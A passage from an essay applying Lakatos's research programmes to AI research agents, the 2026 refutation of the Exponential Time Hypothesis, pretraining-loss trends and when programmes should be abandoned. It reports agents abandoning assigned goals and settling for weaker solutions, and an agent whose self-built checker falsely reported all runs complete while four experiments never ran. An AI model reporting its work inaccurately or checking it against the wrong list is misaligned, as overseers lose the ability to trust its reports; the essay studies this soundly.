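Lee and colleagues also read 64 of the traces closely. In 34 of them, the agent recognised that it had missed a requirement, then wrote up the shortfall or settled for a weaker solution when it could have gone back. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol developed a method that beat the standard one on part of the data but did worse when fitted to all of it. After many attempts to improve it, the agent acknowledged that the method also needed too much data and performed worse on all three materials used to test whether it transferred. It then wrote the paper around these results. Lee and colleagues object that the agent stopped working on its assigned goal when no deadline forced it to. They do not object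 to negative findings, and reporting a failed method honestly is good practice.

### Fitting the data instead of predicting

An agent that does revise its hypothesis can revise it badly. *Unsatz* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) tested this in November 2026 with some of the strongest models then available. Each agent investigated simulated systems, such as two populations competing for food, without knowing the equations or how many hidden quantities they involved. It chose experiments within a limited budget and proposed equations, and a separate program fitted their numerical values. The score depended only on predictions for experiments the agent had never seen, including extreme starting conditions, unfamiliar interventions and much longer runs. These tests are harder than the held-back orbits Vafa and colleagues used, because the new cases differ in kind from the old ones.

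GPT-6 Astra solved 48 of the 80 systems and Claude Fable 5.1 solved 38. The other seven models each solved between 17 and 24. On the 64 systems without randomness, GPT-6 Astra solved 39, while a set of older statistical and neural-network methods together solved 14. So the best agents can often find a hidden structure. Agents usually didn't fail for lack of data. In 268 of the 490 failed investigations, someone who knew the right form of the equations could have fitted them to the experiments the agent had already run.

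Ji and colleagues found that agents tended to choose revisions that fitted the existing data more closely over revisions that predicted better. In one ecological system, the final equations from a DeepSeek model had 76% less error on the purchased data than its first attempt, but their predictions reached absurd values on a hidden test with larger starting populations. Akaike's penalty is meant to catch this kind of overfitting, which here arose from how the agents chose revisions.

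The weakness does not seem to be in how the models calculate probabilities from evidence. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) tested whether language models update their credences, or degrees of belief, by Bayes' rule, which we used earlier to calculate how many tests a verdict takes. One of their tests used invented protein families so that a model could not rely on remembered facts. After each experiment it performed, the model reported how probable each family was.

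Models that answered without working through the problem generally violated Bayes' rule. Recent reasoning models calculated the exact probabilities in the simpler cases and stayed consistent over more than ten results. When they could also run code, they came close to the right probabilities in cases that have no exact formula.

This is good evidence that current models can update their credences correctly when they have a complete list of hypotheses. In the protein test, the list always included the true family. An agent in one of Ji's systems had to write the list itself, and if the true structure was missing, correct updating would only have shifted its credence among wrong hypotheses.

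### Attempts at a remedy

One remedy is to make the agent keep explicit records. In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026) designed a Hypothesis Evolution Protocol in which the agent registers each hypothesis with a starting credence and can change that number only by attaching evidence. The agent may declare a hypothesis supported once its credence reaches 0.8, or refuted once it falls to 0.2. They tried the protocol on questions about which crystal structures a computer model of atomic forces favours, and why.

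Without the protocol, a GPT-5.5 agent that planned its work in the usual way spent 83% of its steps on tests and none on updating beliefs. With the protocol, the agent's next step after gathering evidence was to update a credence 78% of the time. Part of this difference comes from how steps were counted, since the protocol's tools log every change in credence and the other agent had no such tools. Each agent was also run only three times, and the comparison covers how they worked, not how accurate their conclusions were.

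The records show agents giving up hypotheses. In one run, a textbook explanation started at a credence of 0.50 and fell to 0.14. The agent then proposed a refined version at 0.58, which fell to 0.18. But no hypothesis that started above 0.7 was overturned. Takahara and Mizoguchi suggest that the agent may have given high credences only to hypotheses that deserved them, or may have tested its favourites too gently. Overly gentle testing would be a serious problem for a programme's hard core, because the people working on a programme usually give its hard core a high credence.

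*One Reflection Is Not Enough* (Ma, Chu and colleagues, 2026) addresses Duhem's problem with a system called SAGE. When an experiment fails, SAGE proposes three to five possible causes, citing evidence for each, and a separate critic scores them. A fixed rule then determines whether to refine the method, redesign the experiment or replace the hypothesis. Code that produces no measurements goes to a separate repair step.

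SAGE obtained usable measurements on 11 of 12 research topics, compared with 5 for the same system without this kind of diagnosis. The simpler system had technical accidents on two topics, and without those topics the results are 9 out of 10 and 5 out of 10. The simpler system only ever refined its current approach. But under a strict conference standard, the papers from both versions scored only 2 or 3 out of 10.

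SAGE replaced its hypothesis on only two topics. In both, the logged cause was a "phantom run", apparently one without real data, rather than a failed prediction. Ma and colleagues also designed SAGE to keep the hypothesis and refine the method when an experiment works properly but finds a weak or negative effect, provided SAGE is confident that the data are valid. This safeguard prevents hasty rejections, but it also acts as a built-in negative heuristic. SAGE is therefore better evidence that agents can repair experiments than that they can abandon hypotheses.

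A third approach gives the agent several rival theories from the start. In *EvoSCM*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) had agents maintain six causal models at once. Each model specifies which quantities affect which, and by what equations. The agent records what every model predicts, runs an experiment for which the predictions differ, and revises the models that predicted the result poorly. A revised model survives only if it also accounts for the earlier experiments.

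Researchers tested the system on 22 simulated worlds with unfamiliar physical laws, five times each. With GPT-5.5, the success rate rose from 7% to 56%. They then removed parts of the system and scored how well the agent explained each world, to see which parts mattered.

| Version of the system | Explanation score |
|---|---|
| Complete, with six rival models | 75.1% |
| Free rewriting of models in place of targeted revisions | 70.7% |
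| One model instead of six | 63.3% |
| Ordinary agent without the system | 51.6% |
| Hypotheses in plain text instead of causal models | 48.2% |
| Experiments chosen at random | 47.5% |

Removing the explicit models and the experiments designed to distinguish between them caused the largest losses. The rules for revision mattered much less. Under those rules, the agent first adjusts numbers and equations, and adds new links or hidden quantities only if the evidence requires them. The overall gain is far larger than the 1.5% from Ríos-García and colleagues would suggest, so the software around a model can matter a great deal if it changes how the agent handles hypotheses.

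In *The Greatness of Science Cannot Be Planned*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried a much simpler approach on the same set of worlds. They reviewed 31 earlier runs and found two kinds of failure. One agent had submitted a law that missed the agent's own data by 3.7 times the expected error. Another's law fitted all of its data but was wrong, because the agent had tested only mild conditions, under which the right and wrong laws agree.

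The researchers responded by showing the agent, after every experiment, how badly its current law fitted the data and what range of conditions it had explored. The agent had to acknowledge these readings in one sentence before continuing. When the same readings appeared at the top of the prompt instead, the agent went through an entire run without mentioning them.

He and colleagues report one worked example, a world with three hidden kinds of particle. Without the readings, the agent tried twelve laws and submitted one with the wrong form. Its explanation scored 0.4, below the 0.75 needed to pass. With the readings, the agent also tried twelve laws, but in the fourth round it wrote that the misfit was far above the noise and decided to test whether the particles carry different charges. Its final explanation scored 1.0, and the error in its predicted paths was ninety times smaller. One pair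 of runs shows that the idea can work, but not how often. He and colleagues limit their proposal to searches within a stated problem and exclude cases where the agent has to change what counts as the problem.

### From a single hypothesis to a hard core

These experiments are about hypotheses within one task, whereas years of work across a field can depend on a programme's hard core. An agent that revises its hypotheses well may therefore be no better than anyone else at recognising that a programme has failed.

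Researchers in a programme also carry its assumptions from one problem to the next. Ji and colleagues tested a small version of this by giving agents equations from one system and asking them to investigate a related one. When the two systems shared a mechanism, agents with correct equations for the first solved the second in 15 of 42 attempts, and agents without them in 5 of 64. When the second system lacked that mechanism, the figures were 2 of 42 and 1 of 64. Correct assumptions helped where they applied, but where they did not, successes were too rare to tell whether the old equations had held the agents back.

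*UltraDiscovery* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of whether agents give up a core assumption. The agents first learn a theory that every visible object in a simulated world is a separate individual that works at its own rate. The theory fits the first examples exactly. The agents then explore five regions, and in each they find something the theory does not explain. Every anomaly has a plausible local repair, such as a capacity limit in one region and a priority list in another. In fact, several visible objects can be a single hidden individual that acts through them in turn. An agent can state this explanation only by giving up the theory's first axiom.

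Across eleven models, agents that had to find the explanation themselves retracted the axiom in an average of 46% of episodes. None proposed the hidden individuals or restated the theory in new terms. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, which ran in their makers' own software, made discoveries in more of the regions, and one of them did restate the theory.

At the end of each episode, the agent predicted the outcome of an intervention it had not seen. A scripted route could collect the necessary readings in 39 actions, but no agent limited to 200 actions predicted the outcome exactly, including those given a general description of the hidden law. The only exact prediction came when Li and colleagues allowed 600 actions, supplied the description and lined up the evidence from different regions.

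The agents often rejected the axiom but lacked a replacement. Lakatos would have told them to keep it until they had one, as astronomers kept Newton's theory. The axiom was also easier to give up than a real hard core would be, because the agents had learned it from a short introduction with five objects and none of their earlier work relied on it. By contrast, a language model's training data includes thousands of textbooks and papers that take the hard core of an established field for granted.

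### When the researchers are copies of one model

In a human field, people with different training tend to doubt different things. A field that relies on many copies of one model could lose much of that variety. Suppose that ten reviewers examine a theory and each has a 20% chance of noticing a particular flaw. If they work independently, the chance that at least one notices it is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%

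If the ten are copies that notice exactly the same flaws, the chance stays at 20%. For real copies, the chance is somewhere in between, because two runs of one model usually differ a little.

The results from Zhao and colleagues give some idea of how far repeated runs help. With GPT-5.5, 62 of 110 runs succeeded (56%), with five runs in each of 22 worlds. If every run had the same independent chance of success, all five would fail in only about 1.6% of worlds, or fewer than one of the 22. In fact, all five failed in eight worlds, while 62 of the 70 runs in the other fourteen succeeded. More copies of the same agent would probably have kept failing in those eight. Some of the eight may be so hard that a different model would fail there too.

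Checks can inherit a blind spot in the same way. Lee and colleagues describe a project in which Claude Fable 5 planned a set of experiments but left four of them out of the program that launched the runs. It then wrote a checker to confirm that all the experiments had finished, but built it from the launcher's list instead of the original plan. The checker reported that 41 of 41 runs were complete. The agent kept relying on that report in its later reviews, and the four experiments never ran.

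Using models from different companies should help where their mistakes differ, but sometimes they make the same mistakes. The eleven models that failed to propose the hidden individuals in the study by Li and colleagues came from six families.

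## Two fields under automated labor in 2026: computational hardness and language-model pretraining

In October 2026, AI systems refuted an assumption that theoretical computer scientists had relied on for 27 years, and a productive field lost one of its main assumptions. A month later, OpenAI published figures showing that its language models had begun to improve much faster at predicting text. The pretraining programme had sped up without anyone overturning its assumptions.

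### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

The refuted assumption concerns 3-SAT, a problem that starts with a list of conditions, or clauses, on variables that can be true or false. Each clause mentions at most three variables, as in "x is true, or y is true, or z is false". The task is to find out whether any assignment of true and false satisfies every clause. With n variables there are 2ⁿ assignments, so trying them all for 100 variables would take about 10³⁰ attempts.

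Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP. If they are right, no algorithm solves every case of 3-SAT in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. But an algorithm that took 2^√n steps for n variables would still be consistent with P ≠ NP. For 10,000 variables, it would need 2^100 steps, while exhaustive search needs 2^10,000.

In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed a stronger conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). Under ETH, there is some constant c > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case. A stronger version, SETH, covers k-SAT, in which a clause may contain up to k variables. Under SETH, for every ε > 0 there is a k for which no algorithm solves k-SAT in 2^((1−ε)n) steps, so exhaustive search is nearly optimal when k is large. SETH implies ETH, so refuting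 ETH would also refute SETH.

The known algorithms for 3-SAT fitted the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) well. According to *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*, a web page that tracks the record, the best method in August 2026 took about 1.307ⁿ steps, or 2^(0.386n). Researchers kept lowering the coefficient in the exponent by tiny amounts, but if ETH is true, they can never bring it arbitrarily close to zero.

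### How one conjecture supported hundreds of results

Theorists used ETH to derive limits on other problems by means of reductions. A reduction is a procedure that turns any case of one problem into a case of another with the same answer. For example, a standard reduction turns a 3-SAT formula with n variables and m clauses into a network of N points, where N is at most a constant times n + m. The new question is whether the network contains a set of points of a given size with no two joined, a problem called Independent Set. The argument then goes as follows, writing o(N) for any quantity that grows more slowly than N:

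1. Suppose an algorithm solves Independent Set in 2^o(N) steps.
2. Then anyone can solve 3-SAT in 2^o(n+m) steps by applying the reduction and running that algorithm.
3. A theorem called the sparsification lemma splits any formula into a manageable number of formulas with at most a constant times n clauses each, so 3-SAT takes 2^o(n) steps.
4. This contradicts ETH. If ETH is true, no such algorithm exists.

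Some reductions produce larger outputs. For planar networks, which can be drawn on a flat surface without crossing lines, N grows like (n + m)², and the same argument rules out only algorithms whose exponent grows more slowly than √N. Many planar problems have algorithms with an exponent of about √N, so ETH explained why nobody had found anything much faster. The field's purpose was to provide such explanations. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) describes fine-grained complexity, the study of exactly how much time problems need, as an attempt to explain why textbook algorithms have not been improved for decades.

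SETH gave limits even for easy problems, such as finding the fewest edits that turn one string into another. The usual method takes time proportional to the square of the strings' length, and under SETH no method can do substantially better. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) estimate in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* that hundreds, if not thousands, of published lower bounds rest on ETH.

### The refutation

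On 16 October 2026 an internal Claude model at Anthropic found an algorithm that solves 3-SAT in 2^o(n) steps. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), the model produced 14 million tokens (word fragments) and had no human input. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation. A model at OpenAI had independently reached a similar result, which OpenAI announced on 26 October in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. Anthropic's paper appeared the next day.

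Both algorithms count the satisfying assignments, which also settles whether there are any. OpenAI's takes at most

2^(O(n log log n / √log n))

steps, apart from a polynomial factor, where O(…) means "at most a constant times". The fraction log log n / √log n shrinks towards zero, so no constant c > 0 can satisfy ETH. It shrinks extremely slowly, though. With logarithms to base 2 and the constants ignored, it is 0.66 when n is 2¹⁰⁰ and still 0.13 when n is 2¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰.

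These algorithms will never make any computation faster. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's method is an exhaustive search on any formula with fewer than 2¹³¹'⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. The observable universe contains roughly 2²⁶⁶ atoms. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) reduces the threshold for Anthropic's method, but also estimates that no algorithm of the same general design can help with 3-SAT below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables. ETH is still false, because it was a conjecture about what happens as the number of variables grows without limit.

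OpenAI also published its proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks that every step follows from the definitions and the rules of logic. Readers therefore don't have to trust the model's reasoning, but a person still has to check that the formal statement means what it should. Szeider checked the statement and found it correct. The Lean version has (log log n)² where the manuscript has log log n (Popular AI, 2026, *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*), a slightly weaker bound that still refutes ETH. Anthropic formalized its result in Lean too.

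Human theorists quickly made the argument easier to follow. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs within two days, as Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) on the blog Computational Complexity. A month after the announcements there was a more elementary proof, which *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) brought to a wider audience. OpenAI had called its manuscripts "raw research data" and asked outside experts to organise the work of understanding them. For ETH, it asked Ryan Williams, along with Impagliazzo and Paturi themselves.

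Two similar conjectures fell in the same month. One was that no algorithm can decide whether three of n integers add up to zero in time substantially below n². The other was that finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network of n points takes at least about n³ time. Anthropic lowered the exponent to 1.9992 for the first problem and, when the lengths are integers, to 2.9995 for the second. Gasarch wrote in *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that three of his favourite assumptions "had a bad month".

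### Whether ETH was a hard core

Lakatos thought that much of mathematics is "quasi-empirical", meaning that mathematicians often adopt a principle because of what it explains, derive consequences from it, and give it up if a consequence proves false. On the traditional view, they instead begin with axioms they are sure of and derive theorems that are equally certain. In Lakatos's account, a calculation or a counterexample can count against a mathematical assumption, as an observation can count against a theory in physics.

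ETH, which nobody could prove, was a good example. In notes written two years before the refutation, almost the only support Gasarch offered for it was that many people had looked for faster algorithms and failed, and he did not count this as mathematical evidence. Each lower bound derived from ETH was also a prediction that nobody would find a fast algorithm for a particular problem. These predictions held for 27 years, though a single such algorithm would have refuted ETH.

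By Lakatos's conditions, then, the field was progressive, and it stayed productive until its assumption was refuted. A new lower bound that relied on ETH appeared in the *Journal of the ACM* in 2026. A textbook on such bounds by Demaine, Gasarch and Mohammad Hajiaghayi, which Fortnow called "badly timed", came out the same year. There was at least one hint of trouble. In 2024 Andreas Björklund and Petteri Kaski proved that a conjecture about tensors, which are many-dimensional arrays of numbers, was incompatible with a hardness conjecture related to SETH, but they did not show which of the two was false. The refutations of ETH rely on tensor methods, and Anthropic's paper cites this result.

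ETH can be called a hard core because so much depended on it. When researchers failed to find a fast algorithm for a problem, they usually tried next to derive the problem's difficulty from ETH, and hardly anyone took the failure as a reason to attack ETH. The course notes *ETH, SETH and Fine-Grained Complexity, Lifting* (Beame, 2024) treat such hypotheses as the starting point of a whole subject.

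However, Lakatos defined a hard core by a decision to protect it, and complexity theorists had made no such decision. In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016), Fortnow wrote that nobody could be completely confident of assumptions such as SETH, although he did not expect anyone to disprove them soon. Others tried to disprove them, and Vyas and Williams's *Results on a Super Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis* (2020) refuted a hypothesis even stronger than SETH for randomly chosen formulas. When the refutation of ETH itself arrived, nobody redefined "algorithm" to exclude it, and the hypothesis's proposers agreed to study the proof.

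ETH fits better in the protective belt. The field's more durable commitments were that some problems are inherently hard, and that reductions from a few central problems explain why many others are hard. ETH was one way of stating how hard a central problem is. On this reading, the theorists who replaced it were repairing the programme.

### Which results survive

A proof that ETH implies some lower bound is still valid, but it no longer gives any reason to believe the bound, which may be true or false.

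Some of the bounds are now known to be false. Independent Set has a subexponential algorithm because it translates efficiently back into 3-SAT. Other bounds are still open. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) considers problems in which the chosen points have to form a connected network. The natural formula for this condition has about n log n variables. With that many variables, the new bound has an exponent of about n√log n · log log n, which is larger than n, so the method gains nothing. Fortnow notes that the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour of n cities, still takes roughly 2ⁿ steps.

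Many bounds still hold in a slightly weaker form. Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed the Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH) in 1990, nine years before ETH. It rules out any algorithm for satisfiability whose running time has an exponent of L^c, such as L^0.99, where L is the input length and c is a constant below 1. The new algorithms do not contradict SH, because their exponent, n log log n / √log n, eventually exceeds n^c for every such c.

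Brunner and colleagues proved that SH is equivalent to "Weak ETH", which makes the same claim about 3-SAT in terms of the number of variables. Their proof had to handle formulas with many clauses, since a formula with n variables can have around n³ of them. On such a formula, an algorithm that solves 3-SAT in 2^((n+m)^0.9) steps, where m is the number of clauses, would have an exponent of about n^2.7, which is worse than exhaustive search. The proof therefore adapts the sparsification lemma. In a simplified version, it splits the formula into 2^(n^0.95) formulas with about n^1.05 clauses each. The algorithm takes about 2^(n^0.945) steps on each one, since 1.05 × 0.9 = 0.945, so the total exponent is close to n^0.95, which is still n raised to a fixed power below 1.

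They could use this result to turn old reductions into new lower bounds. If a reduction turns a formula of size s into a problem instance of size N, where N is about s^b, then SH rules out algorithms that solve the problem in time 2^(N^(1/b − ε)) for any ε > 0.

| Problem | Exponents excluded under ETH | Exponents excluded under SH |
|---|---|---|
| Independent Set, n points | Any that grow more slowly than n | n^(1−ε) |
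| A tour through every point of a flat network | Any that grow more slowly than √n | n^(1/2−ε) |
| Shortest tour of n points in three-dimensional space | Any that grow more slowly than n^(2/3) | n^(2/3−ε) |
| k × k Clique | Any that grow more slowly than k log k | k^(1−ε) |

The last row lists limits on algorithms that are lost when SH replaces ETH and SETH. In k × k Clique, the points of a network form k rows of k, and the task is to pick one from each row so that every two chosen points are joined. Trying every choice takes about 2^(k log k) steps. ETH implied that this was essentially the best possible, but SH does not rule out an algorithm that takes about 2^k steps. SH also cannot replace SETH's limits on problems already solvable in n² steps, because a faster algorithm for one of those would speed up satisfiability by too little to contradict SH.

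### Whether the substitutes are ad hoc

Theorists quickly proposed substitutes. Pasin Manurangsi posted a version of Weak ETH on 27 October, one day after OpenAI's announcement. Weak ETH rules out less than ETH did and predicts nothing that ETH did not, so it fails Lakatos's first condition for progress. Its inventors also knew which algorithm it had to be consistent with.

SH has a much better pedigree, since Stearns and Hunt could not have fitted it to an algorithm from 2026, but the two hypotheses are equivalent. If being ad hoc depends on how someone arrived at a theory, the same content is ad hoc under one name but not the other. This illustrates Musgrave's objection to use-novelty. The age of SH is also weaker evidence than it seems, because theorists searched for an old assumption that the new algorithms had not refuted.

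Other proposals are easier to judge:

- Gasarch suggested, half in jest, that the limit for the three-integer problem might be n^1.5, at least until an AI system reaches 1.499999. Nothing supports that number.
- Another theorist, Li, proposed a family of hypotheses excluding 2^(L/(log L)^c) steps for formulas of length L. The new algorithms refute it for c below 1/2 and leave it open from 1/2 upwards. Theorists could raise c after each new algorithm, much as an astronomer could add an epicycle.
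- Szeider proposed keeping the old limit on k × k Clique as an assumption in its own right. This turns one of ETH's consequences into a premise, but the premise then yields the old limits on several other problems, so the repair explains more than it assumes.
- Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, starts from an older standard assumption. It is that no algorithm can find k mutually joined points among n in time F(k)·n^c, where F is any computable function and c is a constant that does not depend on k. In several cases he recovers the old exponent, including a logarithmic factor that SH would lose. His results exclude only algorithms for which one can compute how large an input must be before a promised saving begins.

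Lakatos's historical study of Euler's formula suggests another way to judge these repairs. For a cube or a pyramid, the number of corners minus edges plus faces is 2. For a cube with a smaller cube hollowed out of its centre, it is 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. Mathematicians could save the formula by declaring that the hollow cube is not a real polyhedron, or by retreating to shapes that seemed safe. Lakatos preferred to find the step in the proof that fails for the hollow cube and build the missing condition into the theorem. Gasarch's n^1.5 is a retreat to what seems safe. Brunner and colleagues came closer to what Lakatos recommended by going back to the proofs and working out how much each reduction still supports.

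They also suggest fallbacks in case somebody refutes SH by saving a fixed power. The first is to conjecture that the exponent cannot fall below some smaller value, and if that fails too, the next is to move to finer measures. Each fallback would predict less than the one before. A field that moved down this list without deriving any new limits would be degenerating in Lakatos's sense. *Inapproximability of Euclidean Steiner Tree* (2026) reports that complexity theorists disagree about whether Weak ETH is a reasonable hypothesis.

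So far, the most novel results have come from the refutation and not from the substitutes. Strassle (2026), in *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time*, used the new algorithms to show that an ordinary computer can imitate one that guesses correctly for t steps in

2^(O(t log log t / √log t))

steps. The refutation thus led to a general theorem about computation, a few weeks after it had removed the support for hundreds of others.

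### A faster fall in pretraining loss

Pretraining is the first and largest stage in making a language model, when a neural network learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. The programme's hard core is roughly the claim that a network gains general abilities as it gets better at this task. The protective belt contains the network's design, the choice of data and the training method.

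Developers measure pretraining by its loss. If a model gives probability p to the token that comes next, the loss on that token is −ln p, and the overall loss is the average over the tokens in a text. A loss of 1 corresponds to a perplexity of e¹, or about 2.7, which means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI published the record of its base models' loss on the company's own code, which the models had not seen. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026) that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

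Researchers had expected the opposite from scaling laws, which relate loss to the amount of computing used in training. A common form is

L = E + aC^(−b)

where C is the computing, E is the loss that no amount of computing removes, and a and b come from fitting the curve to earlier models. If computing grows by the same factor each year, the gap between L and E shrinks by the same percentage each year, so the fall in loss gets smaller and smaller.

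If b is 0.05, close to a value that Jared Kaplan and colleagues reported in 2020, and computing grows fourfold a year, the gap shrinks by about 7% a year. To make it shrink seven times as fast, computing would have to grow by a factor of 4⁷, or about 16,000, every year. These inputs are only illustrative, but they suggest that the acceleration came mainly from better methods or data.

### Whether the faster fall is progress

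Scaling laws have produced novel predictions before. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI described fitting a curve to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and using it to forecast GPT-4's loss on the company's internal code. The forecast gave a definite number in advance and was accurate, so it met both of Lakatos's conditions.

The acceleration is different, because the old curves did not predict it. A supporter can accommodate it by saying that better methods multiplied effective compute by some factor k, and replacing C with kC in the formula. But some value of k will match any loss between E and the old curve's prediction. The repair becomes testable only when k is fixed from one model and has to predict something about another correctly, just as a wavelength calculated from two slits has to work for one slit.

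A lower loss is still a technical gain, even if it leaves the programme's central claim untested. But a developer could lower this loss by training on more code, or on code more like its own, without making the model better at anything else.

Several predictions would be more informative if OpenAI or METR registered them in advance. They could fit a new curve to the 2026 models and predict a larger model's loss before training it. They could also predict the loss on kinds of text that weren't used to choose the new methods, such as court rulings written after the training data ended. The most direct test of the hard core would be to name tasks that current models fail and predict the loss at which a model will succeed. If loss kept falling quickly while performance on such tasks stayed flat, the programme would have a serious anomaly. OpenAI also wrote that AI could "conceivably" bring an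 avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, a claim worded so that a year with few advances would not contradict it.

### Verifiable and open-ended work

In complexity theory, AI labor refuted the assumption itself, the exponential time hypothesis (ETH). ETH was a claim that no algorithm of a certain kind exists, so finding one was enough, and a proof checker could confirm the result without any judgement about the field's health. In pretraining, extra labor changes the protective belt. Each improvement extends the programme, and no value of the loss could refute its hard core. OpenAI's record also does not separate the contribution of AI systems to the acceleration from that of people and additional computing.

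Neither case matches the two arguments about degeneration very well. Complexity theory was not degenerating when ETH was refuted, so there was no failure for labor to hide or expose. The field also has an unusually favourable ratio of tests to repairs.

Both fields give AI systems a clear target. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), see a "growing chasm" between how well AI performs on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. The ETH episode involved both kinds of task. Claude found the algorithm without human input, and Lean could check it. There is no such check for whether a substitute for ETH is a good one. People came up with the main ideas for reviving SH in a discussion, and used OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol to help draft, search the literature and check details of the proofs.

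That division of labor may not last, and nobody has compared the substitutes people chose with those an AI system would have chosen. But most disputes about research programmes are open-ended. Psychiatrists have no equivalent of Lean for checking a theory of depression and no single agreed number to lower, so we can infer little from these two cases about how quickly AI labor would have ended the search for candidate genes.

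## Whether there is ever a point at which a programme must be abandoned

The search for candidate genes for depression lasted about 25 years. A critic could have used Lakatos's conditions to call it degenerating well before the end, but those conditions would not have obliged any psychiatrist to stop, however long the search had lasted. Lakatos set no deadline because he thought a programme could recover after degenerating for a long time.

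Feyerabend, in *Consolations for the Specialist*, argued that this left Lakatos without a usable standard. Lakatos had complained that scientists who follow Popper and drop a theory once an experiment refutes it will lose good theories that needed time to develop. Feyerabend made the same complaint about Lakatos's own standards, in the form of a dilemma:

1. Standards for judging programmes have practical force only if they come with a time limit.
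2. If there is a time limit, scientists will abandon some programmes that would have recovered, which is the fault Lakatos found in Popper's rule.
3. If there is no time limit, a scientist can continue any programme forever without breaking the standards.
4. Lakatos's standards are therefore either open to his own objection or empty.

A more generous limit does not help, because Feyerabend could still ask, "why not wait a little longer?"

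Feyerabend otherwise admired Lakatos's account, and earlier in the same paper he recommended it over Kuhn's. He developed the dilemma in *Against Method* (1975), which he dedicated to Lakatos as "Friend and Fellow-Anarchist", joking that Lakatos's rules allowed as much as his own slogan, "anything goes". Lakatos had known versions of the argument for about six years and had planned a reply, but he died in February 1974. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his surviving letters to Feyerabend contain many threats to demolish him but no counterargument.

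### Programmes that recovered

The second premise needs real cases of recovery, and Prout's hypothesis is one of Lakatos's own examples. Stas's figure of 35.5 for chlorine counted against it for about sixty years. Around 1920 Francis Aston, at Cambridge, used electric and magnetic fields to sort chlorine atoms by mass. About 76% had a mass near 35 and 24% a mass near 37, which gives an average of

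0.76 × 35 + 0.24 × 37 ≈ 35.5

Lakatos wrote that Prout's programme was "later carried through", which is slightly generous. Prout had claimed that atomic weights are exact multiples of hydrogen's, but the whole number in the modern theory is the count of protons and neutrons. An atom of the lighter chlorine isotope has 35 of these particles and weighs 34.97 on the modern scale, while 35 hydrogen atoms weigh 35.27. The weights differ because some mass is lost as energy when a nucleus forms.

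A second case embarrassed Lakatos's followers. In 1974 Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's help, compared two programmes for explaining why some groups score higher than others on IQ tests. He judged that the environmental programme was degenerating compared with its hereditarian rival, which attributed the differences to genes. Flynn, in *Solving the IQ Puzzle*, recalls receiving data in November 1984 showing that Dutch men had made enormous IQ gains in a single generation. His 1987 survey found gains of 5 to 25 points in fourteen countries. Genes could not have changed that fast, so the environment had to be able to produce large differences between groups. The Stanford Encyclopedia concludes that this put the environmental programme ahead.

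The IQ gains do not show what causes any particular gap between groups living at the same time. They are also a poor example of progress in Lakatos's sense. He called a programme stagnating if it only explains chance discoveries after the event, and Flynn found the gains in test records rather than deriving them from an environmental theory. The discovery raised doubts about the tests that both programmes relied on. Flynn wrote that either children had become far brighter than their parents or IQ tests sometimes measure intelligence badly. Akbay argues that the whole field of intelligence testing is degenerate, partly because it has no benchmarks independent of the tests. The case is therefore better evidence that a verdict on a programme can be overturned than that the programme can return to making novel predictions.

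Neural networks are a clearer example of recovery. A unit in an early network added up its weighted inputs and switched on if the total passed a threshold. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book on the limits of networks with a single layer of adjustable weights. The best-known example is "exclusive or", in which the unit has to switch on when exactly one of two inputs is on. With weights w₁ and w₂ and threshold t, this requires

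w₁ > t, w₂ > t, 0 ≤ t and w₁ + w₂ ≤ t

The first two conditions give w₁ + w₂ > 2t. Since t is not negative, 2t is at least t, so w₁ + w₂ > t, which contradicts the last condition.

A second layer solves the problem, but researchers had no established way to train one, and interest faded. Paul Werbos worked out a suitable method, backpropagation, in his 1974 doctoral thesis, which few people in the field knew about. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed what the method could do. Neural networks went out of favour again in the late 1990s, but in 2012 one won a major image-recognition contest with an error rate of 15%, against 26% for the runner-up.

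Suppose that scientists had agreed to abandon any programme that went 15 years without recovering.

| Programme | Unfavourable result or verdict | Recovery | Years between | Outcome under a 15-year limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-number atomic weights | 1860, Stas's measurements | About 1920 | 60 | Abandoned |
| Environmental explanations of IQ differences | 1974, Urbach's comparison | 1987 | 13 | Kept |
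| Neural networks | 1969, Minsky and Papert's book | 1986 | 17 | Abandoned two years too soon |

A 20-year limit would have saved neural networks, but some other programme would presumably have needed 21.

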